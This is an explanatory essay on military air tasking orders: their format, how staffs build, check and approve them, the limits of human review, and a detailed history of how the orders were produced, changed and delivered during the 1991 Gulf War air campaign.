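# Automated air tasking orders and the limits of human review

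## What an air tasking order is and why it is hard to check

An air tasking order (ATO) is the daily order that assigns missions, times, targets and support to all aircraft in a military theater. The air component commander, who commands a joint force's air operations, issues it from an air operations center, the headquarters where staff plan, produce and monitor the order. In a large campaign, one order covers thousands of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Staffs have used software to assemble these orders since at least the Gulf War of 1991, and officers still approve them. How much of an order officers and staff can check depends on the kind of document it is and how much time they have.

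### What the order contains

In a Seventh Air Force account of a 2011 exercise, Colonel Gordon Anderson of combat operations called the air tasking order "an execution schedule for everyone that is flying" over the next 24 hours. The order gives targets, call signs, controlling agencies and the number and type of aircraft, but normally leaves the details of each route to the units that fly it, according to *Automatically Generating a Distributed 3D Battlespace*, a thesis by two Air Force captains (Murray and Quigley, 2000).

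The staff build the air tasking order from the master air attack plan, a short plan of targets, forces and times. Several companion documents go with the order. The special instructions (SPINS) hold the standing rules and procedures, including an edited version of the rules of engagement. The airspace control order reserves blocks of airspace and routes and, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Component Commander Handbook* (2023), is the means of reconciling the needs of everyone who wants to use the airspace. A line in the air tasking order can therefore be correct on its own and still break a rule in the special instructions or cross a block of airspace that someone else has reserved.

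The order travels as formatted text. Systematic, a vendor of military messaging software, notes that such messages are compact enough to go by teletype or fax, and that until 2008 the American standard required text with slashes between the entries. In that style, as 5jotters' *How to read the ATO* sets out, a hyphen marks an empty field and a double slash ends the line. The line below is invented, and it packs into one line what a real order spreads over several:

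`2147/901FS/4F16/PINTO 21/INT/0417 BRIDGE 3518N11642W/0315Z/2GBU12 EA/OLIVE 60 0225Z 24K/4211//`

| Entry | Meaning | What has to be true elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2147 | Mission number | No other mission has it |
| 901FS, 4F16 | The unit, a fighter squadron, and its four F-16s | The squadron has four aircraft and crews ready that night |
| PINTO 21 | Radio call sign | No other flight in the air is using it |
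| INT | Interdiction: attacking enemy forces and supplies before they reach the front | The attack plan calls for this mission |
| 0417 BRIDGE 3518N11642W | Target number, description, latitude and longitude | The bridge is at that point, still stands, and is a permitted target |
| 0315Z | Time over target, in Greenwich time | Escorts and jammers arrive at the same time |
| 2GBU12 EA | Two 500-pound laser-guided bombs on each aircraft | The squadron has the bombs, and they can break this bridge |
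| OLIVE 60 0225Z 24K | Tanker call sign, refueling time, and 24,000 pounds of fuel for the flight | The tanker is in reach and has that much left to give |
| 4211 | Transponder code, by which friendly radars identify the flight | No other aircraft has the same code |

A reader who has only this line can confirm almost nothing in it. Whether each entry is correct depends on another line, another document, what is in a squadron's bomb store or what is on the ground in the target area.

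### Who makes, checks and approves it

The order is the product of a repeating process called the air tasking cycle. *Joint Air Operations* (2019), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on the subject, divides the cycle into six stages. The joint force commander, who commands the forces of all the services in an operation, first sets objectives and decides how to divide the air effort among them. A targeting team then merges target nominations from the army, navy and other components into one ranked list. A "cut line" on the list marks the point below which there will probably not be enough aircraft to reach the targets. Next, planners match aircraft and weapons to targets. A production team writes and distributes the order, the units plan and fly their missions, and analysts assess the results to inform the next round of guidance.

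Planning an air tasking order takes 72 to 96 hours. Much of that time is for physical work. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) notes that ground crews need time to prepare aircraft, and aircrews need time to plan and then fly in from distant airfields. Since a new order takes effect every day, several are always in progress. AIAI's *Air Tasking Order*, which uses a definition based on 1990s doctrine, describes three at once. By 2016 the U.S. Air Force counted at least five: one each in strategy, detailed planning, production, execution and assessment. Only one is in production at a time, so the production team has about a day to work on each.

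The current rules on who does what are in the U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024), a mandatory manual of June 2024. Together with the joint doctrine on target lists, they divide the work like this:

| Product | Who makes it | Who checks it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air operations directive (the commander's guidance for the day) | Strategy guidance team | Chief of the strategy division | Air component commander |
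| Target list | Targeting team | Chief of combat plans, who settles disputes between components | Joint force commander or a delegate |
| Master air attack plan | Attack plan team | The same team, then the chief of combat plans | Air component commander, before production of the order |
| Air tasking order | Production team | The same team | No separate approval by the commander; the chief of combat plans answers for an order that units can execute |
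| Airspace control order | Airspace managers | The same managers | The same managers, on behalf of the airspace control authority |
| Special instructions | Specialists in each subject, through a SPINS cell | The specialists | A level of command that each center sets for itself |
| ATO change (an alteration after publication) | Duty officers; technicians type it in | Duty officers, with everyone the change affects | Senior offensive duty officer or chief of combat operations |

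The commander's approval therefore applies to the attack plan. The attack plan team presents it in a decision briefing, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the plan as normally a graphic depiction. The U.S. Air Force handbook for air component commanders advises them to express the division of effort in percentages or weights rather than sortie counts. At that level of detail, a commander can judge whether the plan attacks the right things with enough force and at a tolerable risk. The commander does not see the transponder codes, which the production team handles, or every mission side by side. The production team merges the attack plan with the separate plans for airlift, the other services and coalition partners only after the approval, so a clash between a strike and an airlift mission may first become visible in the merged file.

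The U.S. Air Force manual requires the production team to "provide quality control" of the merged order, but the planning chapter gives that duty a single line, with no method and no standard for how many entries to examine. It leaves such detail to separate tactics publications and to checklists that each center writes. The team also has to work with the airspace managers to remove airspace conflicts and to keep its databases accurate. Its technicians are enlisted specialists in the planning software, chiefly the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS), in which staff assemble the order. The officers who represent the different aircraft types, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, sit on the attack plan team instead. They review the missions a final time before exporting them to TBMCS, so the people best placed to notice an absurd bomb load do their closest checking before the complete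 order exists.

The same planning chapter does not assign the flying units any check of the order. The production team obtains receipts from recipients where it can, but a receipt shows only that the order arrived. Units do read the lines that concern them. Murray and Quigley describe how unit planners take their tasks from the order and work out each aircraft's mission with their own planning software. A crew plotting PINTO 21's route would soon discover that its tanker was 300 miles out of the way. This is probably the most knowledgeable reading any line gets, but it comes late. It also covers only one unit's missions, because a squadron has no particular reason to study the lines of a wing on the other side of the theater.

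After publication, the work passes to the combat operations floor. A duty officer who wants to move PINTO 21 to a new target has to coordinate the change with every affected duty officer, liaison, controlling agency and wing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that staff must make sure the right weapons and fuses are available for the new target. The aircraft may already be loaded with bombs when the target changes. Long-range bombers based outside the theater sometimes take off before the staff have finished the order that covers their attack, and their crews work from the latest draft.

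### Three kinds of fault

Some faults are malformed entries. Transponder codes of this type use only the digits 0 to 7, so if a technician types 4281 for PINTO 21, the entry cannot be right, regardless of the military situation. A computer can run a format check for this kind of fault perfectly in a moment. Murray and Quigley built a version of the order in a structured data format. A file that lacked a required entry failed its validity test, and the software at the next step could not process it. Passing such a test shows that each field contains the right kind of entry.

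Other faults are conflicts between entries that are each acceptable alone. For example, two flights may have the same call sign, or be assigned the same block of air at the same minute. Finding these faults requires a cross-check, which compares entries with one another. The military calls this deconfliction when the conflict is over airspace, time or supporting aircraft. Software does it well where the rule is explicit and the data are in the file, but it has to make the right comparison. Suppose OLIVE 60 has 90,000 pounds of fuel to give and four flights are each scheduled to receive 24,000 pounds. It can supply any two or three of them, but all four need 96,000 pounds, so the last flight would go short. A program that compares entries only in pairs would pass the order.

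The third kind of error is an entry that is well formed and consistent with the rest of the order but factually wrong. For example, the target bridge may have fallen yesterday, or the coordinates may belong to a different bridge. Only a reader who knows the particular fact can catch the error. An experienced F-16 pilot can see that a bomb is too light for a concrete span, but has no way to know that an analyst misread a photograph.

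Chance can determine which category a typing error falls into. PINTO 21's target is at latitude 35°18′ north, in the Californian desert. Swapping the last two digits gives 35°81′, which any format check should reject because minutes stop at 59. Swapping the middle two gives 31°58′, a valid latitude 200 nautical miles to the south, near Ensenada, Mexico. A check against the campaign's boundaries would probably still catch that error. Typing 35°13′ instead of 35°18′ moves the target only five nautical miles, which is inside any boundary, so catching the error requires someone who knows where the bridge is.

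Software can take over part of this third job if it has reference data to compare with the order, such as a target database, a list of bomb stocks, or a record of which bases have which aircraft. A factual error in the order can then show up as a mismatch with that data. This helps, but the check is only as good as the reference data. If the target database has the wrong coordinates and the planners copied them into the order, the two match and the software finds no error.

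### The arithmetic of reading

An order of 2,900 sorties, roughly a day's flying in the Gulf War of 1991, would take one person 24 hours and 10 minutes to read once without a break, at 30 seconds a sortie. The order is in force for only 24 hours. The time available beforehand is also short. The Joint Chiefs of Staff normally have the components send in their offers of and requests for aircraft at least 36 hours before the order takes effect, which is when work on the attack plan begins. The staff must use those 36 hours to write the plan, hold the commander's briefing, and produce and distribute the order, and the units still have to plan their missions before takeoff.

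A reviewer also has to compare the lines with each other, because any two could conflict. An order with 2,900 lines has 2,900 × 2,899 ÷ 2, or 4,203,550, pairs. At one second per pair, one person would need about 49 days without a break to check them all.

Adding readers does far more to shorten the reading time than to help check pairs of sorties for conflicts. Ten people with 290 sorties each finish in two hours and 25 minutes, but each sees only the 41,905 pairs within their own share. The ten shares together contain about 419,000 pairs. The other nine tenths of the possible conflicts are between sorties assigned to different readers.

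These figures overstate the real task, in some respects by a lot. Aircraft mostly fly in groups, and the order lists missions rather than individual flights. If the average mission has four aircraft, 2,900 sorties make 725 missions, which one person could read in about six hours, and the number of pairs falls to 262,450. If each mission lasts three hours and takeoffs are spread evenly around the clock, only a quarter of those pairs, about 65,600, are in the air at the same time. If the theater is also divided into ten equally busy areas and each mission stays inside one, about 6,600 pairs remain. These assumptions are crude, but planners rely on reductions of this kind. They plan attackers, escorts and jammers together as a strike package, and the airspace control order separates other traffic by route, height and time. For a computer, even the full four million comparisons are a small job,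 provided that someone has defined what counts as a conflict.

Discarding pairs of missions that never meet misses some conflicts, because missions also depend on one another through the aircraft that support them. The attack plan has to account for refueling and for air defense suppression, the missions that jam or attack enemy radars and missiles, and there are seldom enough tankers and jammers for every package to have its own. Suppose the jammers that protect PINTO 21 at 0315Z are due to cover a second package, 150 miles away, at 0400Z. If OLIVE 60 reaches its refueling track half an hour late, PINTO 21 arrives over the bridge at 0345Z, and the jammers must either wait for it or leave on time for the second package. The second package shares no airspace, target or tanker with PINTO 21. Someone who compared only their two lines in the order would find nothing wrong, because the two missions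 are connected through the jammers' line and the delay began in OLIVE 60's.

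## Building, approving and reading the order in the Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition spent five months preparing before it began its air campaign on January 17, 1991. Tankers were the first part of the order to fail that month. Lieutenant General Charles Horner was the air component commander. His air operations center, then called the Tactical Air Control Center, was in the basement of the Saudi air force headquarters in Riyadh. The fullest account of how his staff made the daily order is the first volume of the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Its counts come from the center's own logs and databases. It relies heavily on interviews for what went on inside the center, some of them conducted more than a year after the war, and it warns that memories fade.

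### The targeting cell and the production division

For the first four months, two groups of planners worked in parallel. Horner's regular staff planned the defense of Saudi Arabia and published a daily order, much of it for training flights. A second group, nicknamed the Black Hole, planned the attack on Iraq with about thirty officers under Brigadier General Buster Glosson. An offensive plan was politically sensitive, so very few of the regular staff knew what the second group was doing. The Black Hole wrote its first order in late August on personal computers, printed it after hours on the regular staff's printers, and had it carried by hand to a few trusted officers in each wing.

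Horner merged the two groups in December 1990. The Black Hole became the core of a targeting cell, formally named Guidance, Apportionment, and Targeting, and a separate production division turned the cell's plan into the order. That plan was the Master Attack Plan, as the master air attack plan was then called. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, the cell's chief planner, led the work on it and updated it by hand. The U.S. Air Force survey gives roughly this schedule for one order, in Riyadh time:

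| When | Step | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before, mid-morning | Discussion of the targets | Horner and the cell's planners |
| Late afternoon | Draft of the Master Attack Plan | Targeting cell |
| 19:00 | Briefing on the chosen targets | General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theater commander, and his staff |
| 20:00 | Last review of the attack plan | Glosson and Deptula |
| Overnight | Aim points, strike packages, call signs, mission numbers and a "sanity check" | Night targeting cell |
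| One day before, 04:30 | Handover of the target planning worksheets | Night targeting cell to production division |
| By 14:00 | Remaining details | Officers who knew each type of aircraft |
| By 18:00 | Finished order goes to the units | Production division |
| 05:00 the next morning | Order takes effect | Flying units |

The production division typed the order into the Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), which organized the entries, printed them and sent them out. Each central processor took input from 20 terminals in the center and fed 11 remote terminals at air bases and control posts. Horner's command had three processors by December and needed five more. CAFMS was mainly a tool for typing and distribution. The production division was responsible for adding tankers and keeping missions out of each other's airspace, and the survey's description doesn't suggest that CAFMS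 did either for them. A different program, the Combat Airspace Deconfliction System, helped another branch build the airspace control order, and no other major Air Force command had it.

Each mission went from the attack plan to a worksheet and then into the computer, with a chance of a copying error at each step. Deptula kept the worksheets because the production staff already knew the form, and he thought dropping it would risk losing information.

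Horner and Schwarzkopf approved the choice of targets early in this sequence. Horner recalled that Schwarzkopf changed only the attacks on Iraqi army divisions. The 19:00 briefing was scheduled for 23 hours before the order went out. Nobody had assigned call signs or refueling times by then, so the generals' approval did not cover them.

Specialists in each aircraft type sat with the cell and were the people best able to catch a bad assignment. Deptula said they would tell him if a strike package had something stupid in it. In the afternoon, he and Glosson looked for changes to make to the order as the production division assembled it, and the planning staff then did a general quality check. The order could still change after these checks. Before the December merger, the regular staff had accepted no changes after 11:00 on the day before an order took effect, but the merged organization had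 no such rule.

Other services and allies also had some say. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Duncan, who worked in combat plans during the war, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Responsive Air Support* (1993) that the word "order" is somewhat misleading. Staff asked each force, through its liaison officers in the center, which targets it could best attack, so that no force had to take on an unsuitable target. This is a useful check because a liaison officer knows things about his own aircraft that a planner may not. However, the U.S. Air Force survey suggests that the check was uneven. The services' joint process for choosing targets applied mainly to Kuwait, while the planners responsible for Iraq relied more on their own sources.

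### Two days in five months, then one day in an evening

In the five months before the war, the targeting cell wrote complete orders for the first two days, and couriers took them to the wings. The cell also finished the Master Attack Plan for Day 3, but Horner would not let it write the full order for that day. He thought the first two days were already "too precise" and wanted the planners to start reacting to events as soon as the fighting began.

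Strikes, escorts, jammers and tankers depended on each other so closely that changing one mission affected many others. Major General John Corder, Horner's director of operations, recalled that in December 1990 it took a week to work through the effects of a few changes to the plan. Even though the planners had months to check their work, they were surprised that there were not four or five midair collisions with tankers on the first day.

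The order for Day 3 was due at 18:00 on Day 2. Corder had expected the assembly to take two or three hours, but it took nine or ten. At 22:00, only 30 to 40 percent of the order existed, including some of the most important strike packages. With seven hours left before the order took effect, Corder sent the wings the part that existed.

These figures come from a May 1992 interview with Corder, who was involved in the quarrel described below. They are consistent with each other, because if the staff began two or three hours before the deadline, nine or ten hours of work would have ended between midnight and 02:00. The survey's database lists 2,441 planned sorties for Day 3, so much of the missing part probably reached the units later that night or by another route.

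A sizable share of the planned strike packages did not fly, partly for lack of tankers. The center's log of changes shows only about 35 canceled sorties for that day. The survey infers that the other canceled strikes were left out of the order and moved to later days. A wing could not have found these omissions by reading the order, because a missing strike leaves no faulty line in it. Someone would have had to compare the order with the Master Attack Plan to find them.

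The attack plan for Day 3 already existed, so the delay that evening came from assembling the order. The targeting cell had held planning exercises on January 6 and 13, and in the second it practiced turning this plan into an order. The rest of the center did not take part in the exercises. Until the first day of the war, the production staff had not seen the kind of worksheets the cell would send them. Corder also believed that Glosson would send people from the cell to help assemble the order, but none came.

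Major Mark Rogers, Deptula's assistant, concluded from the January exercises that only he, Deptula and Glosson thoroughly understood the air campaign, and that either he or Deptula had to be in the cell at all times. So very few people could have told the production staff whether an odd-looking entry was a mistake.

### Was assembly a clerical job?

Glosson thought the production division was bad at an easy task. In an interview in December 1991, he said that up-to-date computers and "a few sergeants" could have put the order together, and he called the work a "mechanical cookbook process." Corder described officers trying to coordinate many details at once, in a different room from the people who had written the plan. According to Corder, Glosson came down during the first few days, saw the chaos and decided the staff were inept.

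The chain of command did little to settle the matter. Glosson worked for Corder as chief of campaign plans, but he also commanded the fighter wings and in that role answered directly to Horner. Horner said later that he sometimes let Glosson and Corder fight it out.

Glosson was right about part of the work. Copying target numbers from worksheets, giving each flight its own transponder code and sorting missions by unit all follow fixed rules, and a better program could have done them in minutes. Assigning tankers took judgment. The Master Attack Plan did not list them, so the production division had to add them, and when there were too few in the right places, someone had to decide which strike would go without. A sergeant could type in that decision, but making it well required knowing which targets mattered most, and the production staff had been told very little about that.

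Day 3 therefore supports Corder on the need for coordination. It is weaker evidence that the job needed a large staff of officers, because the division was doing the work for the first time. In the second half of the war the order came out earlier, even though most of those days had more sorties than Day 3.

### The repair to tanker planning

On Day 4, the match between tankers and the aircraft that needed them got worse. The planners had taken five months to assign each tanker to particular strikes on a tight schedule for the first two days, and they were still trying to do the same kind of planning in one day. Brigadier General Patrick Caruana of Strategic Air Command, which supplied the tankers, said the staff had worked out the original plan "down to the minute."

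The planners then stopped assigning tankers to particular packages. Instead, the order gave each tanker an orbit with a set area and altitude, and strike aircraft went there for fuel. In the earlier example, OLIVE 60 was scheduled to refuel PINTO 21 at 0225Z. Under the new method, if OLIVE 60 was late, PINTO 21 could refuel from another tanker in the orbit, and the jammers waiting farther along the route would not have to choose between two strikes.

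The planners also kept some tankers in reserve. Caruana recalled scheduling no more than 265 to 275 tanker sorties a day, which left about 25 to send wherever problems arose. Corder remembered the number falling from between 270 and 290 a day to about 250. The U.S. Air Force survey credits Glosson with the idea, but Corder and Caruana each described it as their own. All three accounts agree that the schedule had been too tight and that adding slack solved the problem.

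The change also made the order easier to check. With fixed appointments, a reviewer has to confirm that each tanker and its receivers can be in the same place at the same minute. With orbits, the reviewer mainly has to check that each orbit has enough fuel for the aircraft due there in each period, which takes far fewer calculations. But a squadron could no longer count on a particular tanker. According to Deptula, Glosson expected strike package leaders to find their own tankers in the air if they had to.

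### Too many sorties and too little time

Glosson said after the war that the planning system should have supported 1,500 to 2,000 sorties a day, and that the largest number anyone had run through it in an exercise was 2,400. By Day 10, he was asking for more than 3,000. According to the survey's table of planned sorties, the order exceeded 2,400 on 39 of the campaign's 43 days and 3,000 on nine. Staff were trying to put more missions through CAFMS than its terminals could comfortably handle, while the targeting cell kept changing hundreds of sorties a day. Glosson admitted he had not realized at the time how close the software was to its limit.

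He wanted the order out between 15:00 and 17:00, but for the first three weeks it came out between 18:00 and 21:00. That left eight to eleven hours before it took effect for crews with early missions to read it, plan their routes and have their aircraft loaded. When the order was going to be late, the cell often telephoned the wings to tell them what was in its first two or three hours. This let the crews start planning, but some of them were working from a conversation that nobody else could compare with the written order.

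### Getting the order to the units

CAFMS sent the order directly to Air Force wings that had a terminal. The staff worried from the start that the system would fail or become overloaded, so small jets also flew paper copies to the bases throughout the war.

The Navy's aircraft carriers had no CAFMS terminals. In the early weeks of the deployment, operators in Riyadh punched the order onto paper tape and took it to a Navy communications van. The van sent it by satellite to a switching center on Guam, which relayed it by another satellite to ships a few hundred miles from Riyadh. At first, the tapes did not fit the Navy's message formats. The services tried sending the order over the military's general message network, over a command network whose satellite link proved unreliable, and through the Pentagon. They also tried a program to convert the format. The fastest method was to fly a copy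 out to the ships in an S-3, a carrier-based aircraft.

The carriers' reliance on aircraft to deliver the order was avoidable. In a 1989 exercise, the two services had installed CAFMS on the command ship USS Mount Whitney and successfully sent it an order of 1,000 sorties, but neither service then installed the system on other ships. During the war, General Ronald Yates, head of Air Force Systems Command, said that new equipment was getting the order to all coalition forces faster than ever before, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Command and Control a War* (1991). That may have been true of the air bases, but the carriers still had to wait for aircraft to bring them the order.

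### Finding the right lines

Sources differ on how long the order was. The same Air & Space Forces Magazine article describes a new 600-page computer printout each day. *Marines and the Air Tasking Order*, an excerpt from a history of the Marines in the war, gives the length as several hundred pages and adds that the order overwhelmed Marine and Navy communications. The length presumably varied by day and by how each unit printed the order.

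The order grouped missions by unit and listed each unit's missions by time over target, so a squadron could find its own missions without reading the whole order. The U.S. Air Force survey reproduces the first page of an order for December 1, 1990, when the coalition was still training. The page begins with a unit labeled C41, presumably the carrier Midway, whose hull number was 41. One of the unit's entries is for A-6E attack aircraft, with code letters that refer to remarks at the end of the unit's section. One remark refers to the tanker section of the special instructions, and another identifies the radar plane to contact. To understand a single mission, a planner might thus have to read the entry, the remarks and the special instructions.

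The missions in a strike package shared a code, but the order listed the bombers, escorts and jammers under their own units, possibly hundreds of pages apart. To check whether the whole package made sense, a reader had to search for the code and collect the lines. This layout suited a squadron looking up its own tasks, but it made cross-checks between units very laborious on paper.

A team at the center helped crews of airborne radar planes by extracting the parts of the order they needed. Two new airborne command posts carried the order on an optical disk, which their staff could search and sort. Sorting by package code would have immediately grouped a strike's scattered lines, but most units had only the printout.

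### The Marines' generic entries

The Marines dealt with the order by putting less detail into it. General Royal Moore, who commanded the Marines' aircraft, explained in an interview with the magazine *Proceedings*, reprinted in the Marine Corps' *Anthology and Annotated Bibliography* on the war, that they entered their jets generically. The order might show two F/A-18s at 02:00, but no squadron would know that those two were its own. The Marines decided later who would fly and relied on the special instructions, which they had helped to coordinate. Moore said this gave them enough flexibility to do anything they wanted.

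The Marines left their helicopters out of the order but kept the Air Force informed. Moore said that entering every Marine sortie would "just clog it up." Marine aircraft flew about 18,000 sorties in the war, half of them in the last five days. Those five days averaged about 1,800 sorties a day, three quarters of the largest number anyone had put through the planning system in an exercise.

Air Force planners also used the order to control which targets took priority across the theater, and the Marines had kept some of their aircraft out of that process under an agreement reached in September. *Marines and the Air Tasking Order* illustrates why with the headquarters of the Iraqi III Corps, which faced the Marines in Kuwait. The Marine commander's staff tried several times to have it added to the air component commander's target list, but it never qualified as a strategic target, and the Marines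 eventually attacked it with the sorties they had held back.

A generic entry reserves a time and gives other units a rough idea of what to expect. Because it commits the Marines to little, it seldom needs correcting, but it also gives a reviewer little to check. A reviewer in Riyadh could see whether two F/A-18s at 02:00 would crowd another flight, but not whether the squadron had the aircraft or the right bombs for whatever target it would eventually attack.

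At first the Navy wrote down exactly what it was going to fly, as the process required. Moore recalled that after a few days the Navy began writing its entries the way the Marines did.

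## Errors and changes in the Gulf War orders

Unlike the Marines' generic entries, most Air Force entries in the order gave a particular unit, target and time, so historians can compare them with the attack plan and with what crews reported afterward. The U.S. Air Force survey made this comparison for two strike packages on January 21, 1991, the fifth day of the campaign. It chose them to illustrate how hard it was to plan at wartime speed, so they don't show how common such errors were.

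### Two strike packages on January 21

One package consisted of F-16 fighter-bombers from the 363rd Tactical Fighter Wing, at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates. The other consisted of eight F-111 bombers from the 48th Tactical Fighter Wing, at Taif in western Saudi Arabia. The planners began work on that day's attack plan at about 08:00 on January 19 and had produced at least five versions by 20:02 on January 20. The table shows how both packages appear in each document, with all times converted to Riyadh time.

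| Document | F-16 package | F-111 package |
|---|---|---|
| Attack plan, two drafts of January 19 | 40 aircraft, Baghdad area, 16:00 to 16:30 | 8 aircraft, Tallil area, 05:30 to 05:45 |
| Target planning worksheets | 24 aircraft, Baghdad area, 16:15 to 16:30 | Tallil area, 05:30 to 05:45 |
| Attack plan printed at 14:27 on January 20 | 40 aircraft, Baghdad area; changed in pencil to H2 and H3 airfields, 07:00 to 07:30 | Tallil area |
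| Attack plan printed at 18:48, signed by Glosson | 40 aircraft, H2 and H3, 07:00 to 07:30 | Tallil area; changed in pencil to H2 |
| Order, sent at 18:55 | 24 aircraft, Baghdad area, 16:15 to 16:30 | H2 |
| Attack plan printed at 20:02, signed by Glosson and Deptula | 40 aircraft, H2 and H3, 07:00 to 07:30 | Tallil area |
| What the crews reported | 24 aircraft bombed a suspected chemical weapons plant and Al Taqaddum airfield, between 16:00 and 16:30 | 2 of the 8 aircraft bombed H2 |

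Both packages needed air defense suppression from F-4Gs, which fire missiles at radars, and from EF-111s, which jam them. On the worksheets, the planners gave both packages the same F-4G and EF-111 missions. Planners commonly did this when two targets were close together and the attack times matched, but Baghdad and Tallil are about 200 miles apart, and the attacks were about 11 hours apart. The production division included this assignment in the order.

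A cross-checking program could have found the conflict only by treating each mission number as a single flight and applying a rough limit on how long such a flight can last. Checking only whether the jammers could get from one target to the other in time would have missed the conflict, because covering 200 miles in 11 hours requires a speed of only about 18 miles an hour.

The targets were a separate problem. On January 20, someone decided to send both packages to the H2 and H3 airfields in western Iraq. The F-16s' new target had been penciled on the 14:27 printout by the afternoon, but it never reached the order. The F-111s' new target did reach the order. Its only surviving trace in the attack plans is a pencil note on the copy printed seven minutes before the order went out, so the production staff had probably heard about it earlier by some other route. The survey found no record of the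 reason for the change.

If both changes had reached the order, the two packages would have been in the same part of Iraq, perhaps within two hours of each other, and could have shared jammers much more easily. Only one change was made, so the packages were still far apart, because H2 is about as far west of Baghdad as Tallil is southeast of it.

Glosson signed the plan too late to prevent any of this. On the normal schedule, he and Deptula would have finished their last review on the evening of January 19. The first version he signed was printed at 18:48 on January 20, so he approved it at most seven minutes before the order went out, and possibly afterward. It differed from the order in the number of F-16s, their attack time and the targets of both packages. The 20:02 version, which Deptula also signed, still had all of these differences.

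The center's log of ATO changes records a change that sent the F-16s to a third set of targets, a chemical plant and Al Taqaddum airfield, about 30 miles west of their original targets. Neither the plant nor the airfield appears for this package in the order or in any version of the attack plan. All 24 aircraft took off and attacked in the original afternoon period.

The F-111s did much worse. Controllers in an airborne radar plane turned back four of the eight because there was no tanker for them, and two more aborted because of computer or navigation faults. The survey does not explain the missing tanker. The planners had moved the F-111s' target by more than 300 miles, and perhaps nobody moved the tankers to match. The F-4G mission also aborted. The EF-111s flew as scheduled, but the survey could not establish where they went, so it is unclear whether the double assignment left either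 package without protection.

A lack of tankers may also explain why the F-16 package shrank from 40 aircraft to 24. GulfLINK (1996), the US military's online archive of declassified Gulf War records, has a diary from an F-16 unit that lost many sorties for this reason. On January 20, the unit launched 24 of the 40 aircraft scheduled for its second mission, and the next day its first mission shrank from 48 aircraft to 24. The diary does not name the unit, so it may describe a different wing.

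The targeting cell kept its own record of which aircraft had hit which targets. It listed 40 F-16s and no F-111s as having bombed H2 that day. Forty was the number in the attack plan, so someone had probably copied the plan into the record as if the crews had flown it. The record also listed eight F-16s for the attack on the chemical plant and omitted the 16 that bombed Al Taqaddum. The wings' mission reports had the right details, but they were not addressed to the cell. Because the cell's record included a raid on H2 that never happened, a planner who relied on it could have removed H2 from the next target list.

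### What the change log counted

The center's change log was handwritten. To estimate how many sorties each entry affected, the survey matched the log with the records in CAFMS, the system the staff used to type and send the order, and with its own database of sorties. For the whole campaign, it counted 116,818 planned sorties and 22,942 changed ones, or about one change for every five planned sorties. The first five days look like this:

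| Day | Planned sorties | Sorties changed | Changed, as a share of planned | Target changes | Timing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,759 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 68 | 2% | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 2,441 | 449 | 18% | 76 | 36 |
| 4 | 2,311 | 813 | 35% | 116 | 57 |
| 5 | 2,286 | 975 | 43% | 124 | 83 |

The jump came with the order for Day 3, the first that the staff had to finish during the war. The zero for Day 1 may reflect missing records, because officers only began the log with the order for Day 2. Record-keeping also improved during the war, which may explain some of the later growth.

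For Days 6 to 39, the survey gives a mean of 518 changed sorties a day, with a standard deviation of 129. The daily figure ranged from 220 on Day 13 to 747 on Day 28. The survey left out Days 3 to 5 because of bad weather and the staff's inexperience, and the last four days because of the ground offensive. It argues that the figures would have varied less if the staff had settled into a routine, and suggests that early changes may have caused more changes on the following days. This is possible, but there was no time during the survey to compare the daily figures with other likely causes, such as new intelligence, missile launches or tired staff. A single decision could also move dozens of aircraft, so the totals would have varied even if the number of decisions had been steady.

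The figures count affected sorties. The log had far fewer entries, with 19 for Day 2, 158 for Day 39, and commonly 80 to 100 a day until the last ten days of the war. At that common rate, the average of 518 affected sorties is five or six per entry, and there was an entry about every 14 to 18 minutes, day and night. For each one, somebody had to tell the units involved and find out what else the change affected.

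According to the survey, its numbers should be read only to the nearest ten. The log often omitted the number of aircraft, so the survey estimated it from the type of mission. Staff made many changes by telephone and never wrote them down. The total also includes sorties that staff added after the order was published, so it is not strictly a share of the original.

Added up over the campaign, the survey's daily figures give this breakdown:

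| Kind of change | Sorties | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| New target, for reasons other than weather | 5,865 | 26% |
| New call sign, mission number or tanker, and unspecified changes | 4,953 | 22% |
| Added sorties | 4,261 | 19% |
| New time over target or refueling time | 3,550 | 15% |
| Cancellations for reasons other than weather, or for no stated reason | 2,508 | 11% |
| All changes because of weather | 1,252 | 5% |
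| Sorties added or diverted to hunt Scud missiles | 553 | 2% |

None of these categories is for errors. A new target could mean that the planners had made a mistake, that another wing had already destroyed the old target, or that a better target had become available. Some of the new call signs and mission numbers probably corrected typing errors, but the log does not separate them from the rest.

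Many changes had nothing to do with errors. GulfLINK's *4404 TFW(P) Combat Operations Synopsis, Day 5* (1996) records thick fog at Al Kharj air base in Saudi Arabia, also on January 21. Sixteen F-16s started their engines at 06:00, and the wing canceled the mission at 06:20. Nothing in the report suggests a fault in the order. Assigning the jammers to two places was a real error, but none of the log entries that the survey connects with the F-16s from Al Dhafra that day deals with it. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes the order contained or how many the staff caught.

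A change meant to fix a problem could make it worse. After a friendly aircraft attacked a U.S. Army artillery radar, Corder ordered the F-4G squadrons to check that the radar signatures stored for their HARM missiles did not include American ones. He thought this had solved the problem. But Brigadier General Glenn Profitt, who commanded the air division responsible for the F-4Gs, replaced the HARMs with other missiles, including the older Shrike. Corder found out two days later and objected that the Shrike was more likely to hit friendly radars. Profitt refused to switch back to the HARMs, and Horner had to settle the matter in Corder's favor.

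### What late changes did to the wings

After the war, the Air Force's Tactical Fighter Weapons Center collected comments from the flying units in a bulletin that the survey quotes. Crews of the F-15E, a long-range attack fighter, wanted at least six hours' notice before takeoff. Several times, they had received changes with little or no time to plan, brief the crews and load the right bombs. They thought changes should be the exception and that non-urgent ones should wait for the next order.

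The F-117 stealth bomber units could accept changes until the pilots walked out to their aircraft, but they said late changes hurt their planning and protection. Each pilot had to work out a route that avoided Iraqi radars and other aircraft, and more than four changed lines made this work dangerously rushed. The units' advice on changes was to "make them early, concise and coordinated or don't make them at all."

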